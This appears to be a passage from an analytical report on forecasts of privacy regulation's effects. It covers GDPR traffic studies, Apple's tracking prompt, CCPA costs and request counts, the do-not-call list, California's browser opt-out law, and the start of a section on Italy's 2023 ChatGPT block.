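In these raw averages, the Europeans gained only about 3% on the others. The 14.9% comes from using logarithms. Zhao and colleagues counted a week with no recorded browsing as zero, and on a logarithmic scale, the drop from a normal week to zero is enormous. Suppose the share of empty weeks rose by 3.5 percentage points more among the Americans and Brazilians than among the Europeans. With normal weeks of 40,000 seconds online and 53 domains, and 1 added to each number before taking logarithms, the effects would be

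$$e^{0.035 \times \ln(40{,}001)} - 1 \approx 45\% \quad \text{and} \quad e^{0.035 \times \ln(54)} - 1 \approx 15\%.$$

These are almost exactly the published results for time and domains. A small difference in how many volunteers went on holiday or stopped taking part could therefore have produced both results, even though Zhao and colleagues report that few people left the panel. The study also has no data from 2017, so it can't adjust for seasonal differences between a European summer and a Brazilian winter.

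Even if the 14.9% is right, it doesn't contradict a fall in visits to the average popular site. Suppose someone visits ten sites ten times each, and later visits those ten and two new ones eight times each. That person visits 20% more domains, but each of the original sites has lost 20% of its visits. Zhao and colleagues found that most sites with a European audience lost about 4.5% of their traffic relative to sites without one, while the largest tenth of sites by number of employees did not. They suspect that people browsed more because they had more trouble finding things. British volunteers entered 4.8% more search terms per topic after the GDPR, relative to Americans.

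The disagreement with Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2026) is harder to explain. According to Miller and colleagues, *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* followed 909 news sites for more than two years and found no effect on total traffic, though pages viewed per user eventually fell by 3.9%. Miller and colleagues say that they can detect the decline in their larger sample, which covers many industries. But they also describe the news result as a precisely estimated zero, and a small sample would normally produce an imprecise estimate. News sites may have fared better than others, or the difference may come from the traffic data, since the news study used Alexa's panel rather than SimilarWeb's. Estimating the effect on news sites alone from SimilarWeb's data would help to separate these explanations.

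According to Miller and colleagues, *The impact of privacy regulation on web traffic* (Congiu, Sabatino and Sapi, 2022) found effects comparable to theirs by comparing visits from different places. Both studies used SimilarWeb data, so the paper is a check on their method but not on their data.

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Visits to 6,387 popular sites | American visits to non-EU sites | −4.88% over 3 months, −10.02% over 18 |
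| Zhao and colleagues | Domains visited by 6,000 volunteers | Volunteers in the US and Brazil | +14.9% over about 3 months |
| Lefrere and colleagues | Traffic to 909 news sites | Differences between groups of sites over time | No detectable effect |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Page views recorded by 1,084 firms | The same sites a year earlier | −11.7% recorded, 0 to −8.1% actual, over about 4 months |

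Miller and colleagues' study deserves the most weight in forecasting whether a particular shop will lose visitors, because the outcome they measured is closest to that question. Zhao and colleagues' data are better suited to predicting whether people will use the internet less, though their published percentages are probably much too large.

### The outside companies that came back

Enforcement of the law was also changing while visits changed. Websites load code from outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising and measure their audiences. Several studies that Johnson reviewed found that sites cut the number of vendors or third-party cookies in May 2018, but the numbers returned to their earlier levels within a few months. Johnson does not think the GDPR alone can explain the rebound. Firms were also learning that regulators were not issuing fines, ideas about what counted as compliance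 were shifting, and the advertising industry was growing anyway.

The law could still have been limiting tracking after the number of trackers returned to its old level, because the number might otherwise have risen further. Lukic, Miller and Skiera (2021), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, compared tracking on 718 sites with and without GDPR protection. Tracking increased over time, but covered sites used an average of 12 tracking companies, compared with an estimated 13 without the law. This estimate is fragile because the data begin in April 2018, which leaves less than two months before the law took effect to check that tracking had followed the same trend in both groups.

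The loss of visitors grew as vendors returned, which casts doubt on the idea that sites lost visitors because they could no longer advertise to them effectively. If cutting vendors had caused the loss, it should have eased when they came back. Some visitors now refused consent, so the returning vendors may have had less useful data, which could explain why the loss grew. Otherwise, the growing loss had a different cause.

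Consent screens kept changing too. Miller and colleagues found that 5.5% of sites had used an outside company's consent software by May 2018 and 22.2% had by December 2019. In eight of the 11 EU countries they studied, the regulator did not take its first recorded enforcement action under the GDPR until 2019. The 18-month figure therefore averages over weeks when sites had just removed their vendors, months when they had restored them, and periods before and after the first fines.

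This weakens the case for applying the estimate to other countries. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that similar opt-in laws in countries such as Brazil probably have similar effects, and that their results may be an upper bound for weaker laws. But websites in another country might remove their vendors permanently, or never remove them at all.

### A forecast made in August 2018

Suppose that on 25 August 2018 the owner of an average site used the three-month estimate to forecast the next 15 months. The site would have 100,000 visits a week without the law, and the owner expects the loss to stay at 4.88%.

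| Months after the GDPR | Forecast visits per week | Later estimate | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 95,120 | 91,820 | 3,300 |
| 7–9 | 95,120 | 89,320 | 5,800 |
| 10–12 | 95,120 | 91,410 | 3,710 |
| 13–18 | 95,120 | 92,030 | 3,090 |

Over the 15 months, the average loss was 8.7%, so the forecast was just over half the actual figure. Comparing the forecast with the 10.02% would be unfair, because that figure includes the three months the forecaster had already seen. A forecaster who used the median would have done worse, predicting a loss of 3.49% when the typical site went on to lose around 10%. The forecaster would have had no warning from the statistical margin of error, which ran from 4.23% to 5.50% for the average site. Every later estimate fell outside that range.

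Extrapolating the trend would not have given an accurate forecast either. By late February 2019, a forecaster would have seen losses of 4.88%, 8.18% and 10.68% in successive quarters. Continuing that trend gives a loss of about 13.6% for the next quarter, but the estimated loss was 8.59%. The extrapolation would have been too pessimistic by 5 points, while the first forecaster's next-quarter forecast was too optimistic by 3.3.

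Nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time, because SimilarWeb changed its methods in July 2019 and recalculated its earlier figures. The errors also measure each forecast against another estimate rather than against the law's real effect. If the gap widened after August 2018 mainly because American visits were growing for reasons unrelated to the law, the August forecast may have been closer to the real effect than the estimates that seem to refute it.

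## Apple's tracking prompt, 2021: how the question changed the answer

Forecasters use App Tracking Transparency, a rule Apple made for apps on its own devices, as a stand-in for a law that makes opt-in compulsory. Under the GDPR, websites designed their own consent banners, and regulators were slow to act against the bad ones. Apple imposed a single prompt on apps worldwide from 26 April 2021, and its software withheld the data when a user refused. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* that these differences make Apple's prompt a cleaner test of opt-in than the GDPR. But Apple also sells advertising, and it wrote the prompt that its competitors had to show.

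### What the prompt asks

Apple gives each device a random number, the Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), which lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. A shoe company can use it to learn that someone who saw its Instagram ad later bought a pair in the company's own app. Apps used to be able to read the number unless the user found the setting to prevent this. Since the iPhone software update iOS 14.5, they have had to ask: "Allow [app] to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites?" The user must choose "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow Tracking". The developer decides when to ask and can add a line about what the data is for.

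Apps can't show the prompt to people under 18, to people who have already refused that app, or to people who have switched off all such requests in their phone's settings (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023, *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*). Some apps never ask, and Apple then withholds the IDFA as it does after a refusal.

Someone who refuses tracking still sees advertisements, but the app can't read the IDFA, and Apple's rules forbid it from identifying the phone in other ways. A developer can still follow people across its own apps, so Meta can connect what someone does on Facebook with what they do on Instagram.

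### Predictions and early counts

Apple announced the change in June 2020, which gave the industry ten months to make predictions. Wurmser's *Apple to Upend In-App Advertising with iOS 14* (2020) collected some of them for the research firm eMarketer. The dating app Bumble, which was about to go public, told investors what it expected, as quoted in The Mac Observer's *Dating App Bumble Latest to Warn of Apple’s Privacy*. Koetsier's *IDFA survey* (2021) reported how 600 consumers said they would respond. MacRumors' *Two-Thirds of iPhone Users Expected to Block Ad Tracking* (2021) gave figures from AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app makers.

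IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* reported the first rates from Flurry, an app analytics company. AppsFlyer published a much higher early rate, which *Before and after GDPR* (2021) lists in its references.

| Source | Date | Basis | Share accepting tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wurmser | October 2020 | Industry estimates | 5–50%, mostly 10–15% |
| Bumble | January 2021 | Expectation for its own users | 0–20% |
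| Koetsier | February 2021 | Survey of 600 people | At most 38.5% |
| AppsFlyer | Early April 2021 | 300 apps on 2,000 devices | 32% (median app) |
| AppsFlyer | 2021 | Early count | At least 41% |
| Flurry | 2021, after launch | 2.5 million devices | 4% in the US, 12% worldwide |
| Kraft and colleagues | March 2022 | US advertising traffic | 36% of those asked, 17% of all traffic |

The usual industry forecast of 10–15% was close to the share of all users whom apps could track (17%), but less than half the share of people who said yes when asked (36%). Wurmser described the industry estimates as shares of users, so the 17% is probably the fairer comparison. Koetsier's survey and AppsFlyer's 32% were both close to the 36%.

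### Why the rates differ so much

Kraft and colleagues had data from a company that bids for advertising space on phones, covering about 30 billion opportunities to show an advertisement each day. For the United States on 31 March 2022, their figures break down as follows:

| Stage | Share passing | Left from 10,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| User is an adult | 93% | 9,300 |
| User has not switched off all requests | 54% | 5,022 |
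| App has asked | 93% | 4,670 |
| User has accepted | 36% | 1,681 |

The 36% and the 17% come from the same data but have different denominators. Both are shares of advertising opportunities rather than of people, so heavy users of apps with ads have a larger effect on them. A year earlier, before the prompt, apps could track 74% of this traffic.

An early figure like Flurry's 4% may be low mostly because few apps had asked yet. IAPP describes it as a share of device users, not of people who saw a prompt. If the other rates in the table had already applied, a 4% figure would mean that apps had asked only 22% of the people they were allowed to ask. That is at least plausible, since *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) found that only 24.7% of the apps studied had declared the permission needed to show the prompt.

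The acceptance rate among people asked can also rise without any more people agreeing. Suppose 30 out of 100 people accept, and then 20 of those who always refuse switch off requests altogether. The same 30 people accept, but they are now 30 out of 80, so the rate rises to 37.5%. Kraft and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries and days, with a larger share of the remaining people saying yes where more people blocked all requests.

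The kind of app matters too. AppsFlyer's rate was around 40% for apps people felt more attached to, compared with 32% for the median app. Country also matters, even though the question is the same. Between April 2021 and the following winter, the trackable share of traffic fell by 55 percentage points in the United States, by 24 in Indonesia and by 46 on average across 19 countries.

Some developers show their own tracking request before Apple's. Adikteev, an advertising company, tested this on players of a casual mobile game, and PocketGamer.biz reported the results. When players saw only Apple's prompt, 73% accepted. When a custom request came first, 80–87% of the players who went on to Apple's prompt accepted it, but those who accepted were only 36–39% of the whole group. About 45% must therefore have agreed to the custom request. A developer could honestly report either 80–87% or 36–39%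 as the acceptance rate for the same test.

Asking first can still make sense, because an app can't show Apple's prompt again to someone who has refused it. The test was small. Its participants had signed up for a survey about advertisements in apps, which probably explains some of the 73%. In a larger experiment in 2021, DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell found no significant effect from an introductory message.

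### Apple's question about its own advertisements

Apple at first personalised the advertisements in its own apps, such as the App Store, without asking users. It added a consent prompt for them in iOS 15, released in September 2021. 9to5Mac thought impending court battles might have been the reason. This prompt emphasises the benefits of personalised advertising, displays the option to turn it on more prominently and doesn't use the word "track". Apple says it treats the two cases differently because it uses data from its own services, while the tracking prompt concerns data from other companies. Britain's competition authority raised concerns about the difference in *Appendix I Considering the impacts of Apple's ATT*.

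Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, tested how much the difference mattered. Through the polling company YouGov, they randomly showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain one of the two prompts and asked which button they would press. They also varied the company making the request, so some people saw Nike's name on the prompt Apple uses for its own advertising. Of those shown the tracking prompt, 13% said they would accept, compared with 25% of those shown Apple's own prompt. A lobbying paper, *Europe's Cookie Rules Are Broken*, cites this study for a consent rate "as low as 25%" under a proposed European rule, although that figure comes from Apple's own prompt.

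The gap was similar for most companies, so Apple's name can't explain it. Consent rates varied more between companies. The published coefficients imply that about 7% would accept the tracking prompt from X, formerly Twitter, and about 20% from the sports broadcaster ESPN. The two prompts differ in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "track" from that of the buttons. The tracking prompt also made people more likely to believe, wrongly, that accepting would share their location (about 75%, compared with 66% for the other prompt).

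People who like personalised advertisements reacted especially strongly. Baviskar and colleagues put the difference between the prompts at 15.1 percentage points for this group, but their coefficients imply about twice that:

| | Prompt for Apple's own advertising | Tracking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Likes personalised advertisements | 62% | 32% |
| Dislikes them or has no view | 14% | 6.5% |

The 15.1 figure seems to be the sum of average effects for the whole sample, which understates the effect on the people whose answers were easiest to change.

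Two of the researchers work for Meta, which would benefit if Apple had to soften the prompt, though they report that Meta did not fund the study. Random assignment makes the comparison between prompts fairly trustworthy, but the acceptance rates are less so because people were answering a survey, not trying to open an app. Kraft and colleagues' figures imply that about 19% of American users would accept if apps asked everyone and those who had blocked all requests said no, compared with 13% in this survey. Koetsier's survey gave up to 38.5%, nearly three times this survey's figure, for what was supposed to be the same prompt.

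### Ten dollars or twelve

An earlier experiment varied what people started with instead of the wording. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein recruited 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh and gave each a real gift card for completing a short survey. The card was either an anonymous one worth $10 or one worth $12 whose use the researchers would link to her name.

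Some women received one card and could swap it for the other. Others chose between the two, and the researchers varied which card they described first.

| Situation | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Started with the anonymous card | 52.1% (37 of 71) |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% (35 of 83) |
| Free choice, tracked card described first | 26.7% (16 of 60) |
| Started with the tracked card | 9.7% (6 of 62) |

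Everyone counted in the table had the same two options, and swapping took only a moment. Yet about half of those who already had anonymity turned down $2 to give it up, while fewer than one in ten of those without it would pay $2 to get it. The order in which the options were described may also have mattered, but the evidence is weaker, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 18 even if order had no effect.

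Economists call the first amount willingness to accept and the second willingness to pay. If everyone who chose anonymity valued it at exactly $2 and everyone else at nothing, the average value would be $1.04 for women who started with the anonymous card and $0.19 for those who started with the tracked one. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with an average of 2.9 in studies of ordinary goods. People also tend to keep the mugs and chocolate bars they start with, so part of the effect has nothing to do with privacy. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it depends on six women in one group and on a crude assumption about values.

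Both experiments give reason not to treat one observed choice as a fixed preference. An advertiser could cite the 90.3% who kept the tracked card as proof that people don't care about privacy, while a campaigner could cite the 52.1% as proof that most people do. Similarly, before Apple's prompt, people who had switched off tracking accounted for about 21% of adult traffic in the United States, but a year later, 64% of those asked refused tracking. Acquisti and colleagues warn that people's unwillingness to pay much for privacy doesn't show that they don't value it. The same caution applies to campaigners who present high refusal rates under Apple's prompt as the public's settled opinion.

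People's preferences still mattered. Under either of Apple's prompts, those who liked personalised advertising were at least four times as likely to accept as those who didn't. But in these two experiments, the wording and the default changed acceptance rates by a factor of two to five. Britain's near-total "acceptance" under implied consent is a more extreme case. Apple's prompt is due to change in Europe, according to Moonlock's *Apple's anti-tracking prompt will change in the EU. Here's why*, so the 2022 rates may become a poor guide to it there.

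### Lost revenue for apps and shops

Just before the launch, MacRumors reported that the price of advertising in apps might fall by as much as 50%. Kraft and colleagues later estimated a fall of 21% in the United States. They found that advertisers paid 51% more to reach a user they could track, after allowing for differences between apps. Taking the price for an untracked user as 1, the change in the average price is

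$$\frac{0.17 \times 1.51 + 0.83 \times 1}{0.74 \times 1.51 + 0.26 \times 1} - 1 \approx -21\%.$$

With the same premium, the price would have fallen by only 27% even if everyone had refused tracking. The 50% forecast could therefore have been right only if tracking had been worth far more than it was in these data. But the researchers measured the premium only in February 2022 and assumed it had been the same before the prompt, when a much larger share of users could be tracked.

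Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also warned of harm to its advertisers. It claimed in newspaper advertisements in December 2020 that, without personalised advertising, the average small business would make over 60% fewer sales for each dollar it spent. Later research points to a smaller loss. Aridor and colleagues describe experiments on Meta's platform in which Wernerfelt and colleagues found that removing data from outside Meta raised the median cost of winning an extra customer by 37%. At that cost, a dollar buys 27% fewer customers. Aridor and colleagues think this probably overstates the prompt's effect, because Meta could adapt its targeting afterwards.

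Their own study used data on advertising by 2,442 firms and sales at 1,801 online shops. Most campaigns on Meta aim for purchases, and they depend on tracking because the purchases happen outside Meta. After the prompt, the share of people who clicked on these advertisements fell by 37% relative to campaigns that aimed only for clicks. The researchers also used difference-in-differences to compare shops that relied heavily on Meta with shops that relied on it less. Over 18 months, orders at the more reliant shops fell by 22.3% and revenue by 39.4%, relative to the others.

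The revenue estimate has since changed. Aridor and colleagues give 37% in another version of the paper and a range of 8–40%, depending on the method, in the final version (Aridor and colleagues, 2025). "Lost 39% of revenue" is easy to misread as a drop from earlier revenue, but revenue at the Meta-dependent shops mostly stopped growing while revenue at the others continued to grow.

The upper end of the range looks too high. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*, small firms in the study got about 60% of their traffic from Meta. If that traffic had fallen by 37% and nothing else had changed, they would have lost about 22% of their visitors. In a smaller set of shops with direct sales records, which the prompt could not distort, revenue fell by about 20% relative to shops less dependent on Meta. Some of that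 fall may have had other causes, because high-street shops were reopening after the pandemic in spring 2021, which could have hurt young online brands more than established ones.

*Digital Advertising and Market Structure*, by Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues, also found harm. It used Meta's own records and found that industries more exposed to the prompt spent less on advertising and had fewer business establishments. Meta's prediction of harm to apps themselves has less support so far. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, by Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2024), compared Apple's app store with Google's over 18 months. According to Baviskar and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, the number of apps on Apple's store dipped and then recovered, while developers used less advertising software and more payment software.

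Meta's best-known estimate came in February 2022, when its finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would reduce the company's revenue by about $10 billion that year. That is about 8.5% of Meta's 2021 revenue of $118 billion. The estimate was not a pre-launch forecast, because Meta had already watched users respond to the prompt for nine months.

None of these studies measured Meta's total loss, but one result allows a rough check on the $10 billion figure. Aridor and colleagues estimate that heavily Meta-dependent advertisers moved about 4.4 percentage points of their budgets away from Meta, relative to other advertisers. Meta had been receiving more than 75% of those budgets, so it lost up to 6% of its share. That is somewhat less than 8.5%, but it excludes any cuts to total advertising budgets and any money that less dependent firms moved. Meta's revenue fell by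 about 1% in 2022, but competition from TikTok, a strong dollar and a weak economy also contributed.

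## Opt-out rights in the United States: California's privacy act and the do-not-call list

Apple's prompt was opt-in, but American privacy laws are mostly opt-out. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which took effect in January 2020, a firm may sell an adult's data until that person tells it to stop. The national do-not-call list of 2003 applied the same principle to sales calls. Within a year, people had put the equivalent of more than a third of American home phone numbers on the list. In California, most of the large firms that publish figures receive less than one request a year per 1,000 consumers for each right the law provides.

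### How California reached $55 billion

The CCPA gives Californians the right to see the data a firm holds about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale. The state's attorney general had to write detailed regulations and commissioned a forecast of their effects. Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the regulations would cost firms between $467 million and $16.5 billion over a decade. For context, they also made a "back of the envelope" estimate that firms would initially spend $55 billion, about 1.8% of California's annual output, to comply with the whole law.

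They based the cost per firm on a survey by TrustArc, a company that sells privacy-compliance services:

| Employees | Assumed initial cost per firm |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | $50,000 |
| 20–100 | $100,000 |
| 100–500 | $450,000 |
| More than 500 | $2 million |

TrustArc had surveyed only firms with at least 500 employees. California had 9,858 firms of that size, which at $2 million each account for $19.7 billion. The other $35 billion comes from about 560,000 smaller firms, for which the consultants had no survey data. They acknowledged that they might be overestimating these firms' costs and called the result an upper bound.

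Even the $2 million average looks high, since 81% of firms in the survey expected to spend less than $1 million. If firms in the lower cost bands each spent the midpoint of their band, the 4% in the top band, which starts at $5 million, would have to spend about $32 million each to bring the average to $2 million.

The number of firms is even more doubtful. The law covered a business that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, handled the data of at least 50,000 people, households or devices a year, or earned half its revenue from selling data. Roland-Holst and colleagues estimated that 15,643 firms met the revenue test. They had no data for the other two tests, so they assumed that 75% of all smaller firms met one of them, for a total of 570,066 firms. That total includes 53,256 construction firms, most of which would need data on about 137 new people or devices every day to qualify.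 If only the 15,643 firms are counted, the same costs add up to about $22 billion.

The estimate was soon repeated without its caveats. The California Department of Finance (2019) wrote that the initial cost "may be up to $55 billion". TechNet, a technology industry group, wrote that compliance "is expected to cost $55 billion". The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argued in its *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* that the true costs were even higher. QuBit's worst case for the British cookie rule had become a headline in much the same way.

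### The missing forecast of consumers' requests

The consultants did not predict how many people would use their new rights. They wrote a formula for the cost of checking requesters' identities, which included the share of consumers making requests, but they had no data to fill it in. This hardly affects the $55 billion estimate, because a firm must build a system for handling requests even if it receives none.

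The number of people who use their rights matters much more for the benefits. Roland-Holst and colleagues valued the personal data used for advertising in California at over $12 billion a year, by multiplying advertising revenue per user by the number of users. They noted that people would get the full benefit only if they used their rights, but expected that many would want to use them. Their evidence was two surveys in which 68% of people disliked targeted advertising and 90% wanted control over their information. An older poll, cited by the privacy campaign group EPIC, came closer to forecasting behaviour. In 2000, 90% of internet users said they would always or sometimes opt out of data collection if they had the choice.

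### Counting the requests

California requires firms that handle the data of at least 10 million residents to publish the number of requests they receive. In *Gaining or Losing Control?*, Corren (2024) collected these figures by hand from the websites of 137 firms for 2020 and 121 firms for 2021. For each right, roughly 80% of firms reported no more than 10,000 requests a year. If each firm had at least 10 million consumers, that is at most 1,000 requests per million consumers a year.

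Other figures come from DataGrail, which sells software for handling requests and so has an interest in showing that requests are common. It reports requests per million "identities", meaning people in its customers' records. IAPP's *Report shows data subjects value protection over access* (2021) gives DataGrail's rate for 2020, and MediaPost's *The DSR Exit Ramp* gives a later one. Some companies have published more recent figures of their own, including Paramount in *CCPA Metrics 2025* and Wells Fargo in *California Consumer Privacy Act record-keeping disclosure*.

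| Compiled by | Year | Requests per million people | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corren | 2020–2021 | At most 1,000 for each right, at about 80% of firms | Firms don't publish how many consumers they have |
| DataGrail | 2020 | 137 for all rights | Covers only its own customers |
| DataGrail | 2023 | 859: 231 access, 347 deletion, 280 opt-out | Same, and worldwide |
| Paramount | 2025 | At most 7 access, 48 deletion | Assumes 10 million Californian consumers |
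| Wells Fargo | 2025 | At most 37 access, 33 deletion | Assumes 10 million Californian consumers |

The 10 million figure matters because Corren suspects that some smaller firms also reported. A firm with 2 million consumers and 9,000 requests would have a rate of 4,500 per million, but it would appear in her group with at most 1,000 per million.

The counts also depend on what firms call a request. Google reported 276 deletion requests from Californians for 2020. But according to DataGrail's *Within Big Tech alone, people exercised their rights to privacy*, more than 15 million Americans deleted some of their data that year with Google's own tools. Microsoft counted people who used its self-service tools and reported about 2.85 million deletion requests from California, while LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, reported two.

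Oracle reported more than 88 million requests to delete data or opt out in 2020. Most came from around the world and were linked to cookies, so one person could have been counted many times. Including figures like these would make an average across firms almost meaningless, and Corren sensibly grouped firms by number of requests instead.

Her groups understate the use of opt-outs, however, because she counted firms that gave no opt-out figures as having received no requests. In 2020, 48 of the 137 firms gave none, mostly because they said they didn't sell data. Without those 48 firms, about 38% had more than 10,000 opt-outs, rather than the published 25%. Only 12% had that many access requests.

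A single firm can receive far more opt-outs than access requests. In 2025, Wells Fargo received 435,500 opt-outs and 371 access requests. The opt-outs came from people in any state, but even if only 12% were from California, roughly its share of the population, that would be about 52,000. Paramount reported 9,456 opt-outs but had no figures for those made through outside tools.

### Sixty million phone numbers

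The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, forecast uptake of the do-not-call list much more accurately. It expected people to register as many as 60 million of the country's 166 million residential phone numbers in the first year, according to destinationCRM's *A Call To End Them All*. Registration opened in June 2003, and people had registered 62 million numbers by June 2004, equivalent to about 37% of residential numbers, according to GAO's *Telemarketing* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors.

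The forecast was slightly easier than it looks, because some states already had lists and could transfer their numbers to the national one. It was also partly a target for the system's capacity. The Sun Journal and Salon (2003) both got the date wrong, reporting that the government expected 60 million numbers by 1 October 2003, when telemarketers had to start obeying the list. The total was just over 55 million by the end of that year, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

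### Two million jobs

The American Teleservices Association, which represented telemarketers, used the government's forecast to predict that 2 million of the industry's 6.5 million workers would lose their jobs (Shafer, 2003, Associated Press). To explain the figure, its director, Tim Searcy, told the Sun Journal that telemarketers made 104 million calls each evening and that, with 60 million people no longer available to call, about a third of employees would lose their jobs.

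Sixty million is 58% of 104 million, so Searcy presumably allowed for calls that could continue. But phone numbers and calls are different units, and a number on the list might have received three calls an evening or none. The size of the industry was also uncertain. Salon put employment at 4 million in 2001, and a third of that is only 1.3 million jobs. The Washington Times (2004) reported the association's forecast as 2.5 million jobs out of 6 million.

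The list also left much of the industry unaffected. Firms could still call existing customers, and charities, political fundraisers, survey companies and most sales calls to businesses were exempt. In NBC News' *Telemarketers' last stand*, Thomas Cardella, who ran a call-centre company, called the 2 million forecast "ludicrous".

Some people did lose their jobs. The Christian Science Monitor's *As phones go silent, more telemarketers are jobless* reported that the media company Gannett had closed a telemarketing division with 19 full-time and nearly 400 part-time workers. The phone company MCI laid off 4,000 telemarketers in March 2004 and blamed the list, although it was also in bankruptcy proceedings. DialAmerica, another telemarketer, laid off 162. These cuts total about 4,600 jobs, but the news reports don't cover the whole industry, and The Washington Times reported that the overall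 total was unclear.

Searcy had told Salon that the 2 million would lose their jobs more or less instantly. That would have been about 1.5% of all American jobs, a loss that would have been hard to miss by the following June. The forecast was therefore almost certainly far too high, at least for the first year. Its registration figure was nearly perfect, so the error was in estimating how many jobs those registrations would eliminate.

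### Why so many more people used the list

Comparing 37% with 0.1% exaggerates the difference in how many people acted, because the 37% is the total on a single list and the 0.1% is a yearly rate at each firm. Suppose 1,000 firms each hold data on the same million people, and every person sends one request a year to one of them. Each firm receives 1,000 requests on average, or 0.1%, even though everyone has used their rights. Counts from separate firms therefore can't establish Corren's conclusion that very few consumers use their rights. They do show that people use their rights against only a tiny fraction of the firms that hold their data.

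This is largely a problem of effort. One registration covered most telemarketers, whereas a Californian would have to contact hundreds of firms for the same protection. Telemarketing offers a fairly good test of this, because before the national list, Americans already had the right to tell each company to stop calling. According to GAO, the FTC created the list after finding that this right was ineffective and too much work for consumers. The calls were equally annoying under both systems, so annoyance can't explain why the list worked better. But without a count of the earlier requests, we can't tell how much difference the list made.

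Effort may also explain why Californians opt out more often than they ask to see their data. A firm that sells data must put an opt-out link on its website and can't demand proof of identity from people who opt out. People who request access or deletion often have to prove who they are. In 2020 the average firm granted 74% of access requests and 70% of deletion requests, compared with 85% of opt-outs. But some people may care more about stopping sales than about seeing their data.

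A single list isn't enough by itself to get most households to register. Britain already had one for sales calls, with just over three million registrations by mid-2003, according to Osborne Clarke's *Americans flock to say do not call*. That was roughly 12% of Britain's 25 million or so households, assuming one number per registered household. The share may have been low because British households received fewer sales calls than American ones, or because fewer people knew about the list.

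The do-not-call list was widely publicized. President Bush launched it in the White House Rose Garden, and people registered 13.6 million numbers in the first three days. Publicity seems to have mattered in California too, since most of the requests DataGrail counted in 2020 came in January, when the state's privacy act took effect. By autumn, requests had levelled off at about 13 per million records a month, according to the National Law Review. But the do-not-call list kept growing, and had more than 145 million numbers by the end of September 2007, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Implementation of the National Do Not Call Registry*. People registered more than half of these after the first year.

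Each telemarketing call also reminded people to register, and they could tell afterwards whether registering had worked. People get no such signal when a company sells their data. This difference is a plausible reason for the list's continued growth, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the effort needed to opt out, because the two laws differ in both.

Another possibility is that people don't mind firms selling their data. This is probably not the whole explanation, because most Americans refused tracking when an app showed them Apple's prompt, which took one tap to refuse. But refusing when asked is weak evidence that someone would search for a form. Many people may dislike data sales only mildly, and even a small reduction in effort could greatly affect whether they opt out.

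### Letting the browser object

With an opt-out signal, a person only has to change one setting. When the best-known signal, Global Privacy Control, is switched on, the browser adds a message to its page requests telling each site not to sell or share the person's data. California already requires the websites its privacy law covers to obey such signals. But browser makers didn't have to offer them, as BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) Will Impact* (2025) explains.

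Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Opt Me Out Act in October 2025. The act requires browsers to include an opt-out signal setting that is easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure" (Orrick, *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation*, 2025). It will apply to all browsers on computers and phones from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California's Opt Me Out Act*, 2026).

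The law could provide a much better test of how effort affects opt-out rates than comparing opt-outs from phone calls with opt-outs from data sales. The right to opt out stays the same, but using it on every website takes one action instead of hundreds. Researchers could measure the share of Californian visits that carry the signal before and after January, then compare browsers that add the setting with browsers that already had it. Websites can count these signals without placing a cookie, so the people who object would stay in the data.

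The comparison could still go wrong if browser makers add the setting months early, or if they offer it across the whole country, which would leave no unaffected states to compare with California. News coverage in January could also raise awareness just as opting out becomes easier. A browser company could separate the two effects by showing the setting to a random half of its users when they install an update and leaving the other half, who would see the same news, to find it in a menu.

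DataGrail's *Privacy and AI Trends Report 2026* found that 63% of websites failed to honour the signal or similar opt-outs. At that rate, if 20% of Californians' visits carried the signal and were spread evenly across websites, it would be honoured on only 7.4% of Californians' visits.

The 20% figure is close to the nearest precedent. Before Apple introduced its prompt, 21% of adult advertising traffic in American apps came from people who had switched off tracking. California's browser setting could reach a similar share if people are equally likely to find it. If the share is still below 1% a year after launch, reducing the number of steps needed to opt out will have had little effect by itself, and it will seem more likely that the do-not-call list succeeded because phones kept ringing and the list was well publicized.

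## Italy's ChatGPT block, 2023: users who went around the order

People can also respond to a privacy rule by getting around it. In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for four weeks. Economists soon reported that Italian programmers' output had halved for two days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. They later replaced that result with a very different one.

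### The order and the conditions for return

The Garante issued the order on 30 March, ten days after reports of a data breach that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog’s temporary block on ChatGPT*. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's grounds under the GDPR. The Garante said OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for collecting the data to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI didn't check ages although its terms required users to be at least 13.

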